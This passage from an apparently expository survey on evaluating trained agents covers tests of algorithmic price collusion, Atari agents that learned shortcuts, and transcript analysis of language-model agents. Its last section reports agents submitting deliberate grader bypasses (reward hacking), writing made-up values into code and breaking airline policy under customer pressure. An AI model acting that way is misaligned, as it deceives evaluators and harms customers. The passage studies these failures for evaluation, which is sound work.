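Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced a price *rise* by making one algorithm charge the monopoly price, 1.925, for a period, which gives its rival extra customers. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival again cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then returned as before. The cut seems too large to be simply a way of exploiting the rise, because by the demand formula the most profitable one-period reply to 1.925 is about 1.66.

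The result confirms an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin (2024), who observed in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price rises also lead to aggressive price wars. They also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punish departures from them. The second finding is harder to explain as ordinary collusion, because firms have no reason to defend an arrangement that earns them less than competing would.

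### Why a return is weak evidence

Once learning is turned off, each algorithm's next price depends only on the last pair of prices. There are 225 possible pairs, and each leads to exactly one next pair, which may be itself. The prices must therefore eventually repeat, so every starting pair leads to either a fixed pair or a cycle.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 starting points for every pair. In 914 pairs (89%), every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would return after any disturbance, whether a cut, a rise or a change to both prices at once. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that prices returned from every starting point in 92% of their runs, and took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

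To gauge how surprising it is for prices to return after a forced cut, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers. These policies had no training, so they could not have learned to punish a price cut.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which prices returned | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
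| Average number of separate end points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Returns ending at a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The 70% is close to what a random map would give. If every state in a large map leads to a randomly chosen state, two states picked at random have about a two in three chance of ending in the same place.

A return rate of 99% is only weak evidence of punishment, because prices would return 70.4% of the time by chance. If a real punisher that forgives always returned to the old prices, seeing a return would raise the odds of punishment over pure chance by a factor of only 1/0.704, or about 1.4. Trained pairs do return more often, much faster and usually to higher prices, but a fast, reliable return doesn't show whether the low prices serve as punishment.

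The comparison also weakens the argument from small cuts. Q-learning updates each cell of its table separately, without using the fact that 1.74 is close to 1.78, so the tables lack the smoothness that makes a ball in a bowl roll straight back. A purely mechanical return could easily pass through much lower prices on the way.

It explains less about the drop itself. Prices from a random table would average about 1.70, the middle of the range, whereas the trained rivals nearly always fell to around 1.5. Training must therefore have put low prices in most of the rows away from the settled ones. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that these may be left over from early training, when the rival's prices are almost random and the best reply is about 1.58, whatever happened in the last period. Rows that the algorithm seldom visits later may keep a low price from that stage. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso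 likewise argue that visits concentrate around the settled prices as exploration fades, so the rest of the table stays more or less untrained.

I don't expect leftover values to explain everything, because the rivals often price below 1.58, and in the original experiments random exploration alone updated each cell about 20 times on average. But an untrained row can still look a lot like a threat to punish a price cut.

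Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same 225-row table format. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. The other keeps punishing once it has started, and uses its own last price to record that punishment has begun. Against a rival scripted to undercut for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently. So the format doesn't prevent clear punishment rules, although this doesn't show that Q-learning could find them.

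### The same pattern with and without a threat

Den Boer and colleagues use a small example to show that a drop and return in prices need not come from a reward-punishment scheme. The example has only two prices, the competitive price (low) and the monopoly price (high). The table compares two pairs of policies. In the first pair, both firms play *win-stay lose-shift*, which here means charging the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise.

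| Last prices (firm A, firm B) | Next prices, win-stay lose-shift | Next prices, mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High, high | High, high |
| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low |
| High, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Low, low | High, high | High, high |

If the experimenter forces firm A to cut its price, both pairs produce the same prices. Both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. Firm A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting, so the cut is unprofitable.

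The pairs differ only when firm B cuts its price. Under win-stay lose-shift, firm A responds and firm B loses money. In the mismatched pair, firm A keeps charging the high price, so firm B could undercut it forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Prices in that pair stay high only because firm B's policy never cuts them.

Forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would expose this pair. Such gaps are much harder to rule out when there are more prices. With two prices, a computer can check all 256 pairs of policies, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues therefore want tests of permanent price changes as well as one-period ones, and of rises as well as cuts.

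They also simulated Q-learning with two prices. About 41% of runs ended with both firms playing win-stay lose-shift, and 2.4% ended with both playing *grim trigger*, which responds to a single price cut by charging the low price forever. In about 53%, the two policies were not an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not supported by an effective threat of punishment.

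### The case for punishment

In the same table, all four starting points lead back to high prices under win-stay lose-shift, just as all 225 do in most of the trained pairs. But win-stay lose-shift is a reward-punishment scheme, and in this market it is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is above about 0.27. Finding that every path leads back to high prices therefore doesn't rule out punishment, though it means the return can't be used as evidence for it.

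Calvano and colleagues give a reason why learning might favour forgiving schemes, which return to high prices after a price cut. Algorithms constantly make random price cuts while exploring, so two that never forgave would soon be stuck at low prices. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) supports this explanation. It uses a market simple enough for the researcher to interpret the learned strategies, and the most successful algorithms there learned win-stay lose-shift.

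Nor does the response to price rises settle the matter, because a real trigger rule may react to any departure. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms behave as if they were playing grim trigger:

$$w^*(s)=\begin{cases}p^C & \text{if } s=p^C,\\ p^* & \text{if } s\neq p^C.\end{cases}$$

Here s is the last set of prices, p^C is the collusive price and p* is the competitive price. The rule checks only whether every firm charged the collusive price, so charging more would set off the same punishment as charging less. Epivent and Lambin accept that responding to price rises can be part of an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree, though they note that human cartels are not known to behave this way.

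The dispute is therefore about what a scheme has to achieve. If it only has to make a single one-period price cut unprofitable, most of the 1,024 pairs have one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also require that no other plan of deviation be profitable, and by their calculation nearly all the pairs fail. Their stricter standard seems closer to the economic idea of a threat, since a firm thinking of cheating can choose how to cheat, but the rival's response still deters a one-period cut in most pairs.

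The path prices take after a deviation may be more informative than their return. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) maps the learned responses in small markets with four prices. In some versions of the market, prices pass through a central low-price state after almost every deviation before climbing back, which the paper interprets as punishment. In another version, the map shows no such pattern. A common path through low prices could also be left over from early training, so random or partly trained policies need to be mapped too for comparison.

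### Other markets and other algorithms

Evidence from other settings is mixed, partly because researchers count different things as punishment. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, also studied Q-learning, but in a different market. Two firms sell identical products, so the cheaper one takes all the customers, and demand switches randomly between low and high. In runs where both firms had settled on one constant price, Ye forced price cuts of every possible size and repeated each test a thousand times because demand is random.

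With a discount factor of 0.96, the smallest cut was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and in 31% when it was high. Larger cuts were profitable less often, and the largest never was. After a cut, prices fell quickly, stayed low for several periods and then jumped back, whereas in the original market they climbed back gradually. The cut was profitable more often than in the original experiments, which makes sense because undercutting wins the whole market here.

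Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, returned to the original market but used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose prices from a continuous range. Each price the method tries also teaches it about nearby prices, so it needs far fewer periods. After 50,000 periods, Frick froze the networks and forced a one-period price cut on each firm in turn, across 100 runs. In every run Frick retained, the rival cut its price and prices then recovered.

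That is weaker support than it sounds, because Frick analysed the responses only in the 36% of tests where the cut was unprofitable. A cut from a high price is generally unprofitable only if the rival responds, so selecting the unprofitable cuts nearly guarantees finding a response. About 20% of the excluded simulations also showed a punishment pattern, though one too weak to deter the cut. Including these, roughly half of all cases showed a punishment pattern.

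The 36% is also hard to interpret. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable. A firm has little to gain by cutting a price that is already low, whether or not its rival would punish it. Most of the profitable cuts also gained very little. The median effect over all tests was a gain of about 0.003%, so whether many cuts count as profitable depends on tiny differences.

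Some of Frick's other results are better evidence for punishment. Of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one period, 83% remained unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five periods. In one representative run, prices could settle at either of two levels, one high and one near the competitive price. They returned to the high level after a small departure from it but settled at the low level after a large one. This looks more like a threat than if prices had returned to the high level after every departure, although a single run can't show how common the pattern is.

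Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, the training method that did poorly in the hotel simulator. It reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods, but it did so by charging high prices unconditionally, without punishing price cuts. Soft actor-critic, which did punish them, had an average gain of only about 30%.

*Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) found almost no punishment among deep Q-learning agents in a market where costs rise over time. After 350,000 periods, the researchers forced one firm to charge the competitive price and counted any price cut by the other firm within five periods as support for punishment. Only 2 of 50 experiments met this generous condition. In the other 48, the rival did not change its price, even though profits were well above the competitive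 level.

The wide gaps between prices in their design may have hidden weaker responses. The algorithms chose among 15 markups, from 50% below cost to 200% above it, so neighbouring prices differed by about 18% of cost, compared with about 4% in the original market. A rival that would have cut its price slightly could not do so.

| Study | Learning method | Forced change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
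| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning with a table | One-period cut | Cut unprofitable in over 95% of cases |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning with a table | One-period cut or rise | Cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs; rival's price fell after a rise in 94% |
| Ye | Q-learning with a table, changing demand | One-period cut | Smallest cut unprofitable in 83% (low demand) or 69% (high demand) of cases |
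| Frick | Soft actor-critic | One-period cut | Cut unprofitable in 36% of tests |
| Tinoco and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, rising costs | Cut to the competitive price | Rival cut its price in 4% of experiments |

The pattern is most reliable for Q-learning with a table, and the two neural-network methods give different results, so it is risky to apply a conclusion about punishment from one learning method to another. The random-policy comparison also can't be applied directly to a network that accepts continuous prices, because such a network has no finite list of states to trace. An evaluator could use untrained networks instead, but these often give nearly the same output for every input. Their prices would probably return after almost any disturbance, so a return would be even weaker evidence than it is for a table.

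## Testing a frozen policy with new opponents and in altered environments

A forced price cut lasts for one period, and afterwards each algorithm still faces the partner it trained with. An evaluator can make a bigger change by replacing the partner, or by altering the environment in a way that shouldn't matter to the intended strategy. If a hotel's agent has learned to hold its rates, it should also hold them against a different sensible competitor. If it holds them only against the competitor it trained with, the behaviour is specific to that pair.

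Experimental economists use the same idea when they compare people who keep one partner throughout an experiment with people who meet strangers. Someone who generally cooperates should also cooperate with strangers, while a private convention between two partners should disappear when they play with other people.

The test works only on a frozen policy, one with learning switched off. If two pricing agents meet for the first time, keep learning, and charge high prices a month later, they may have learned the strategy before they met or during that month.

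### Pricing agents with new partners

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their trained pricing algorithms with new opponents but let them keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount that the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. This result is useful to a competition authority examining markets where algorithms keep learning, but its practical meaning depends on how often prices change. Twenty thousand periods take two weeks if firms reprice every minute and 55 years if they reprice daily.

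Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran the first test with learning off, reported in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They used the same kind of market, with 20 possible prices and eight levels of cost, and trained 250 pairs of agents at each level. In training, the pairs gained 70% to 87% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. They then matched agents from runs that differed only in their random starting point. Profits fell to the competitive level on average and stayed there however long the frozen policies played. When the agents could update their policies again, without random exploration, profits eventually returned to a fairly high level.

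Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on their 1,024 pairs, using 2,000 random matchings and starting each one from all 225 possible pairs of last prices. The collusion index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones, equivalent to a price drop from about 1.78 to 1.53, where the competitive price is 1.47. The index was almost the same, at 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled at the same price.

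So the high prices depended on the particular pair, but the agents may still have been punishing each other within their original pairs. Suppose one agent plays grim trigger at a price of 1.78 and another plays it at 1.82. Each treats the other's price as a departure from the agreement, and both charge the competitive price from then on. Their index is 0, although each has a punishment rule. The result for agents with the same settled price makes this mismatch unlikely as a general explanation, but two agents could still differ in how they punish or how they return to high prices afterwards. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out that in repeated games many different strategies can support the same high price.

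In one example, two pairs of agents had settled at the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every starting point, while the other had several possible end points. A new pair, made up of one agent from each, also had several possible end points, but none was the old high price.

The re-matched agents also charge well below the average of about 1.70 that random tables would produce, so the low prices that the forced cuts revealed in the learned tables probably help lower prices here too. Re-matching can't show whether those low prices serve as a threat or are left over from early training.

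### When high prices survive a new partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own last price. At the higher cost levels, these agents learned to charge high prices, and their profits were practically the same with a new partner as with the old one. The researchers conclude that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating on the design of their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own.

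This result also shows that re-matching reveals little about punishment, because the agents that pass the test are the least able to enforce an agreement. A frozen agent that sees only its own last price will post the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so a rival could undercut it indefinitely without being punished.

Profit after re-matching is a poor sign of cooperation if it comes from one firm doing well against a badly adapted rival. When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched agents with a rival whose costs differed from those in training, the collusion index fell by 72% on average, compared with a complete collapse when costs were equal. But much of the remaining profit went to the firm with the lower costs.

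### A partner that would have cooperated

A scripted opponent gives the evaluator more control, because its rule is known exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their trained agents with a partner that plays grim trigger. They started every match with both sides at the cooperative price, because with a random starting pair of prices the partner might treat the first price as an undercut and start punishing at once. It would then behave exactly like an opponent that always charges the competitive price.

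Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the partner within four periods and so permanently lost its cooperation. The agents also did poorly against a wider set of nine scripted opponents. Their index averaged 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The 77% figure shows that an agent that cooperated in training won't necessarily cooperate with a new partner that is willing to. It is weaker evidence about whether the agents understand punishment, because a partner that would punish undercutting posts the same high price as one that wouldn't. A frozen agent that remembers only the last pair of prices can't tell them apart until it has undercut. An agent with a trigger rule might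 also undercut if the partner's cooperative price differed from the one it had met in training.

### Calculating the most profitable response

Scripted opponents test how an agent treats a partner chosen by the evaluator. The evaluator can also keep the original partner and work out how much more reward the agent could have earned against it. This is very hard while both agents are learning, because the partner's policy changes in response to what the agent does. Once the partner's policy is frozen, it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and the evaluator can calculate the *best response* to it.

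Let g(s) be the price that the partner posts after the pair of prices s. If the agent posts p, it earns the profit π(p, g(s)), and the next pair of prices is (p, g(s)). The highest discounted profit V that the agent can earn from each pair therefore satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\big[\pi(p,g(s))+\delta\,V(p,g(s))\big].$$

A computer can start by setting V to zero for all 225 pairs, work out the right-hand side for each of the 15 prices, use the results as the new V, and repeat. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, each round reduces the largest possible error by 5%. After 270 rounds, it is about a millionth of its starting value, and the whole process takes fewer than a million small calculations. If the partner were still learning, the state would have to include its whole table of 3,375 estimates, which would make the method unworkable.

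By this calculation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best response would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so. By comparison, the best response to a grim-trigger partner at the monopoly price in this market is to keep cooperating, so the gain is zero.

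This is consistent with the earlier finding that a forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the same pairs, because that test tried only one size of cut, for one period. Suppose both firms charge 1.925, and the partner's table responds to a cut to 1.66 with a low price but to a cut to 1.80 with 1.925. The forced cut to 1.66 starts a price war. If the firm instead charges 1.80 in every period, its partner keeps charging 1.925, and the firm earns 0.389 instead of 0.338, about 15% more.

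The agent's own mistakes also explain some of the gap. After the forced cut, the agent returns to its old policy, which may choose badly at prices it rarely visited in training. Calvano and colleagues reported much smaller losses, averaging 0.2%, at the prices where their algorithms had settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this figure counts only the gain from changing one step and then resuming the old policy. If no single change increases profit at the settled prices, a better plan can exist only because the old policy chooses badly at some other prices. A firm that could plan better than its own algorithm would still profit from cheating, at least until its partner adapted.

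Training length may also matter. The main set of agents trained for a fixed two million steps, with regular restarts. The researchers also trained five pairs without restarts until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiments. The average gain for these pairs was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to say how much of the difference comes from the longer training, but the gain clearly didn't disappear.

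### Hotel agents without the hotel they copied

The hotel experiments include a milder test of the same kind. Zhu and Chang removed the rival with the fixed pricing rule and matched the repaired agent with the student, which doesn't see the other hotel's prices. Both agents were already trained, and learning was off.

| First hotel / second hotel | RevPAR | Average rate | L1 distance between the hotels |
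|---|---|---|---|
| Student / student | 107.4 / 107.4 | 139.0 / 139.0 | 0.005 |
| Repaired / repaired | 107.5 / 107.5 | 138.9 / 138.9 | 0.002 |
| Student / repaired | 107.6 / 108.0 | 139.4 / 139.5 | 0.031 |
| Repaired / student | 107.8 / 107.4 | 139.4 / 139.4 | 0.029 |

Against the fixed rule, both agents had charged about 140.3 on average, so their rates fell by roughly 1% at most. The L1 distances could stay small even if both hotels lowered their rates together, so the average rates are better evidence that the agents didn't return to selling rooms cheaply.

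Every opponent in these matches, though, was an agent trained to imitate the same pricing rule, so the agents put little pressure on each other. The student can detect an opponent's price cut only through its own bookings. Matches against a scripted hotel that posts 100 every day, or against an agent trained only on revenue, would be more demanding.

Zhu and Chang say that the matches don't prove an equilibrium or show what would happen if both agents went on learning. An agent that still pursued revenue might find that undercutting raises its revenue, and its rival might learn to follow. Zhu and Chang also tried markets with higher or lower demand and with different versions of the rival's rule, but they retrained the agents for each one. These experiments therefore test the training method rather than whether an agent trained in one market would keep its pricing in another.

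### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

In games, an evaluator can alter the environment as well as the opponent. A well-known example is Pong, an Atari table tennis game in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good clue to where the ball is. An agent could therefore score about as well by watching the opponent's paddle as by watching the ball.

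Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) separated the two cues in *HackAtari*. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so the researchers changed the games by overwriting values in memory during play. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the ball behaves as before, but the opponent stands still after returning it until the agent hits it back.

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm on the ordinary game averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained on the altered version from the start reached 18.1, so the new game wasn't too hard for the algorithm. The researchers concluded that the ordinary agents had learned to rely on the opponent's position, which agreed with earlier work from the same group.

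Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent would not have revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. The maps show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's choice, but not how the agent uses it.

### Easier games, with people for comparison

A result from one altered game may not hold for others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained with six algorithms on 17 Atari games, with up to four changes to each. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, then played the altered ones without further training. Most changes were meant to make the game easier or keep its difficulty the same.

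To check this, the researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of the 128 who completed the study properly. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The table gives average scores on the original and altered games for people and two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
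|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

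Raw scores can mislead because an alteration may change how many points are available. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of random play in each version before calculating the change. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play falls 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's margin rises 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4.

People did clearly better on 13 of the 15 altered games. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The alteration to Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player, so it is hard to call it a simplification. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally did worse.

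There are exceptions among the agents too. IMPALA scored slightly higher on Freeway with stationary cars than on the original, and it lost only three points to the lazy enemy in Pong. Even on the altered games, it performed above expert human level on average. Failures are common, but the paper's claim that agents rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm is stronger than these scores support.

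### Unfamiliar surroundings or the wrong strategy

A low score in an altered game could mean that the agent learned the wrong strategy, or that it learned a sensible one but can't apply it to situations it has never seen. Someone who drives well on the right-hand side of the road may drive badly on the left, but we wouldn't conclude that they had never learned to drive.

Blüml and colleagues argue that simplifying a game helps separate these explanations. An agent may fail at a harder game because of the added difficulty, but that is a poor explanation if it fails at a game that people find easier. One of the 2024 experiments shows why human scores are useful. Delfosse and colleagues made a version of Boxing in which the player can punch with only one arm, and PPO's score fell from 90.9 to 1.9. People's scores also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8, so we can't infer much from the drop about what PPO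 had learned.

The argument accounts for difficulty better than for unfamiliarity, because a game can be easier for a person and still look very strange to a neural network. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red reduced a pixel-based PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. An agent trained with the same algorithm on black-and-white masks, which show where objects are but not their colours, scored 259 before the change and 256 after. The pixel-based agent may well have learned to follow the ball but not recognised it in red.

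The human comparison also has weaknesses. Everybody played the original game first, so they had up to half an hour of practice before the altered one, and no group played the original twice to show how much practice alone would help. People also kept learning during the altered game, while the agents were frozen. Their scores were low to begin with. In Pong, the average person's score on the original game was about the same as PPO's score after its collapse. The human results are good evidence that most of the altered games are easier to learn or play, but they don't show that people would pass the test the agents failed, which allowed no learning during the altered game.

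Another check is to train an agent directly on the altered game. This worked in Pong, where PPO scored 18.1. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey, Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, and PPO scored 0 even after training on that version. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its barrels. With fewer other ways to score, the agents apparently never found the points at the top of the level. The zeros from agents trained on the original Kangaroo therefore need not reflect a failure to adapt, since those agents may never have learned to reach the joey.

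For Kangaroo, an evaluator could find this out from a trace of the original game, without needing the altered one. The trace would show how many of the 13,525 points came from punching monkeys and how many came from reaching the joey, the game's intended goal.

The lazy enemy in Pong is the most convincing of these tests because each object looks and moves much as it did in training. Only the link between the opponent and the ball has changed, and IMPALA's agents coped with that. The score alone still leaves some doubt about why PPO failed, which the evaluator could reduce by recording where the agent puts its paddle. An agent that follows the opponent should keep its paddle in line with the stationary one while the ball goes past, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from an agent that is only confused by the new situation.

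## What transcripts of language-model agents reveal behind the score

An evaluator watching a Pong agent has to infer what the agent is following from the paddle's movements. A language-model agent leaves a *transcript* of its messages, its tool calls and their results, and often the reasoning it wrote before acting. The transcript is easier to read than a list of paddle positions, but what the agent wrote and what it did are separate evidence and don't always agree.

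### What a transcript contains and how evaluators read it

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, such as the task, the rules and the available tools. During execution, the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a program that runs code, and receives the result, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The outputs are the submission and its grading, including the grader's instructions and decision.

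An evaluator who suspects cheating needs all the instructions the agent was given, because opening a certain file may be a shortcut in one task and acceptable in another. Collecting these instructions can take some work because they come from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), the company that provides the model, and the *scaffold*, the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools and runs it in a loop.

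A benchmark can easily produce thousands of transcripts, far too many to read in full. The usual procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Read a sample by hand, starting from a broad question such as "why did this agent fail?", and note what else could look like the behaviour of interest.
2. Turn the question into a *rubric*, a written decision procedure that sets out when a label applies.
3. Give the rubric and the transcripts to a language model, which labels each transcript and cites its evidence.
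4. Have people check a sample of the labels, preferably on transcripts that played no part in writing the rubric.

Kirgis and colleagues have a rubric for identifying transcripts in which a customer talked an airline's agent into breaking company policy. The label applies only if a written policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer presses for it anyway, and the agent then grants it. A forbidden refund issued before the customer applies any pressure doesn't count. This distinguishes persuasion from carelessness, which a broader question would probably mix up.

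How much checking the labels need depends on what they are for. If the evaluator is looking for agents that delete a database, there will be few flags and a person can check each one, so the main worry is missed cases. If the evaluator is estimating how common a behaviour is, missed cases and false flags can both make the estimate wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues also recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs may still be worrying, but it hasn't inflated the score.

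### Shortcuts, failures and a leak

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis on a large scale. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. They then used GPT-5 to apply rubrics to 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. People checked at least 30 of GPT-5's flags for one rubric on each of three benchmarks. Because they checked only flagged transcripts, they could tell how many of those flags were wrong but not how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

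In AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, they came across the correct answer eight times in an online copy of the benchmark or in a paper. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent carried on without using the answer. Counting every transcript that contains the answer as cheating would therefore overstate how often agents cheated.

In CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of a scientific paper by running its code. One agent read a figure's label from the source code without producing the figure. Another guessed the results from general knowledge, and a third ran into errors and wrote made-up values into the code. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell a lucky guess from a real reproduction.

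The transcripts also contain many ordinary failures. The table shows how often some of them occurred in failed and successful runs. SciCode consists of scientific programming problems, and a SciCode run counts as successful here if the agent solved at least one part.

| Benchmark | What the transcript shows | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Agent broke an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
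| AssistantBench | Environment blocked the agent | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | A tool call failed | 97.7% | 100% |
| SciCode | Environment blocked the agent | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | Agent broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench | Environment blocked the agent | 40.3% | 10.6% |

The presence of failed tool calls does not explain the failures on SciCode, because every successful run had at least one too. The largest difference, for blocked agents on AssistantBench, is less informative than its size suggests. The rubric applies only if the agent gave no final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed, so much of the difference follows from the definition.

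On AssistantBench, agents that checked their result against a second source succeeded in 76.7% of runs, compared with 55.3% for the others. Checking may well help, but answers to easy questions may also be easier to check. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis of failures. To learn whether an error caused a run to fail, they would have had to restore the run to the point of the error, correct it and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget. Economists studying pricing algorithms faced the same limit of observation, so they intervened by forcing price cuts.

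TAU-bench tests agents on airline customer service, and its official scaffold first shows the model some worked examples. The most consequential discovery from the transcripts was that these examples included tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they excluded the results. The accuracy figures couldn't have exposed the problem, because leaked examples and real skill both raise accuracy.

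### Three ways a pass-or-fail score misleads

Kirgis and colleagues sort findings like these by the conclusion that somebody might wrongly draw from a score.

A benchmark score can misrepresent an agent's ability. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents found published solutions online that contained the exact answers, so their scores overstated their skill at breaking into systems. On CORE-Bench, a grader that accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

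Even an accurate measure of ability may not predict usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Many of their objections concerned readability and the project's own standards. Finding these problems required reading the submitted code, but not the steps that led to it.

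A capable agent can still be unsafe to use. In the leaderboard's airline runs, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Both examples come from the scaffold with the leaked test tasks. The leak invalidates the accuracy figures, but the agents made these errors even with the extra help. The examples were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are.

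Kirgis and colleagues then examined the airline benchmark, using 13 models and a different scaffold. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they left these tasks out, the average chance of an agent succeeding at a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

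The two halves are the same size, so the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks ((40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8). This is consistent with faults that made the tasks nearly impossible. But the search for faults began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and the automated rubric covered only failed runs, so a task that wrongly gave credit would have been harder to find. The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth, though it could be somewhat too high.

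Models with similar scores also had different weaknesses. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores.

### How far an agent went

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rates agent runs with a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A label of "cheated" or "didn't cheat" would treat an agent that briefly looked for a loophole like one that built its whole submission around it. The paper covers 1,300 runs, in which 13 combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 20 long programming tasks five times. A language model helped review each transcript, together with the grader's output, and assigned the score. A score near 0 means honest work, 0.3 or above means the agent took at least one step towards a bypass, such as probing the grader,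 and 0.85 or above means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

The review found at least one such step in 13.8% of runs and a submitted bypass in 10.2%. The table shows the four models with 200 runs each.

| Model | Runs with a step towards a bypass | Runs with a submitted bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1 |

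The two thresholds give different comparisons. GPT-5.5 took a step towards a bypass about six times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but submitted one 52 times as often. GPT-5.5 nearly always submitted a bypass once it had started one, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 usually didn't.

The scaffold also seems to matter. In a closer study of failed runs on ten of the tasks, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one scaffold and 24% with another. Attributing either figure to the model alone would be risky.

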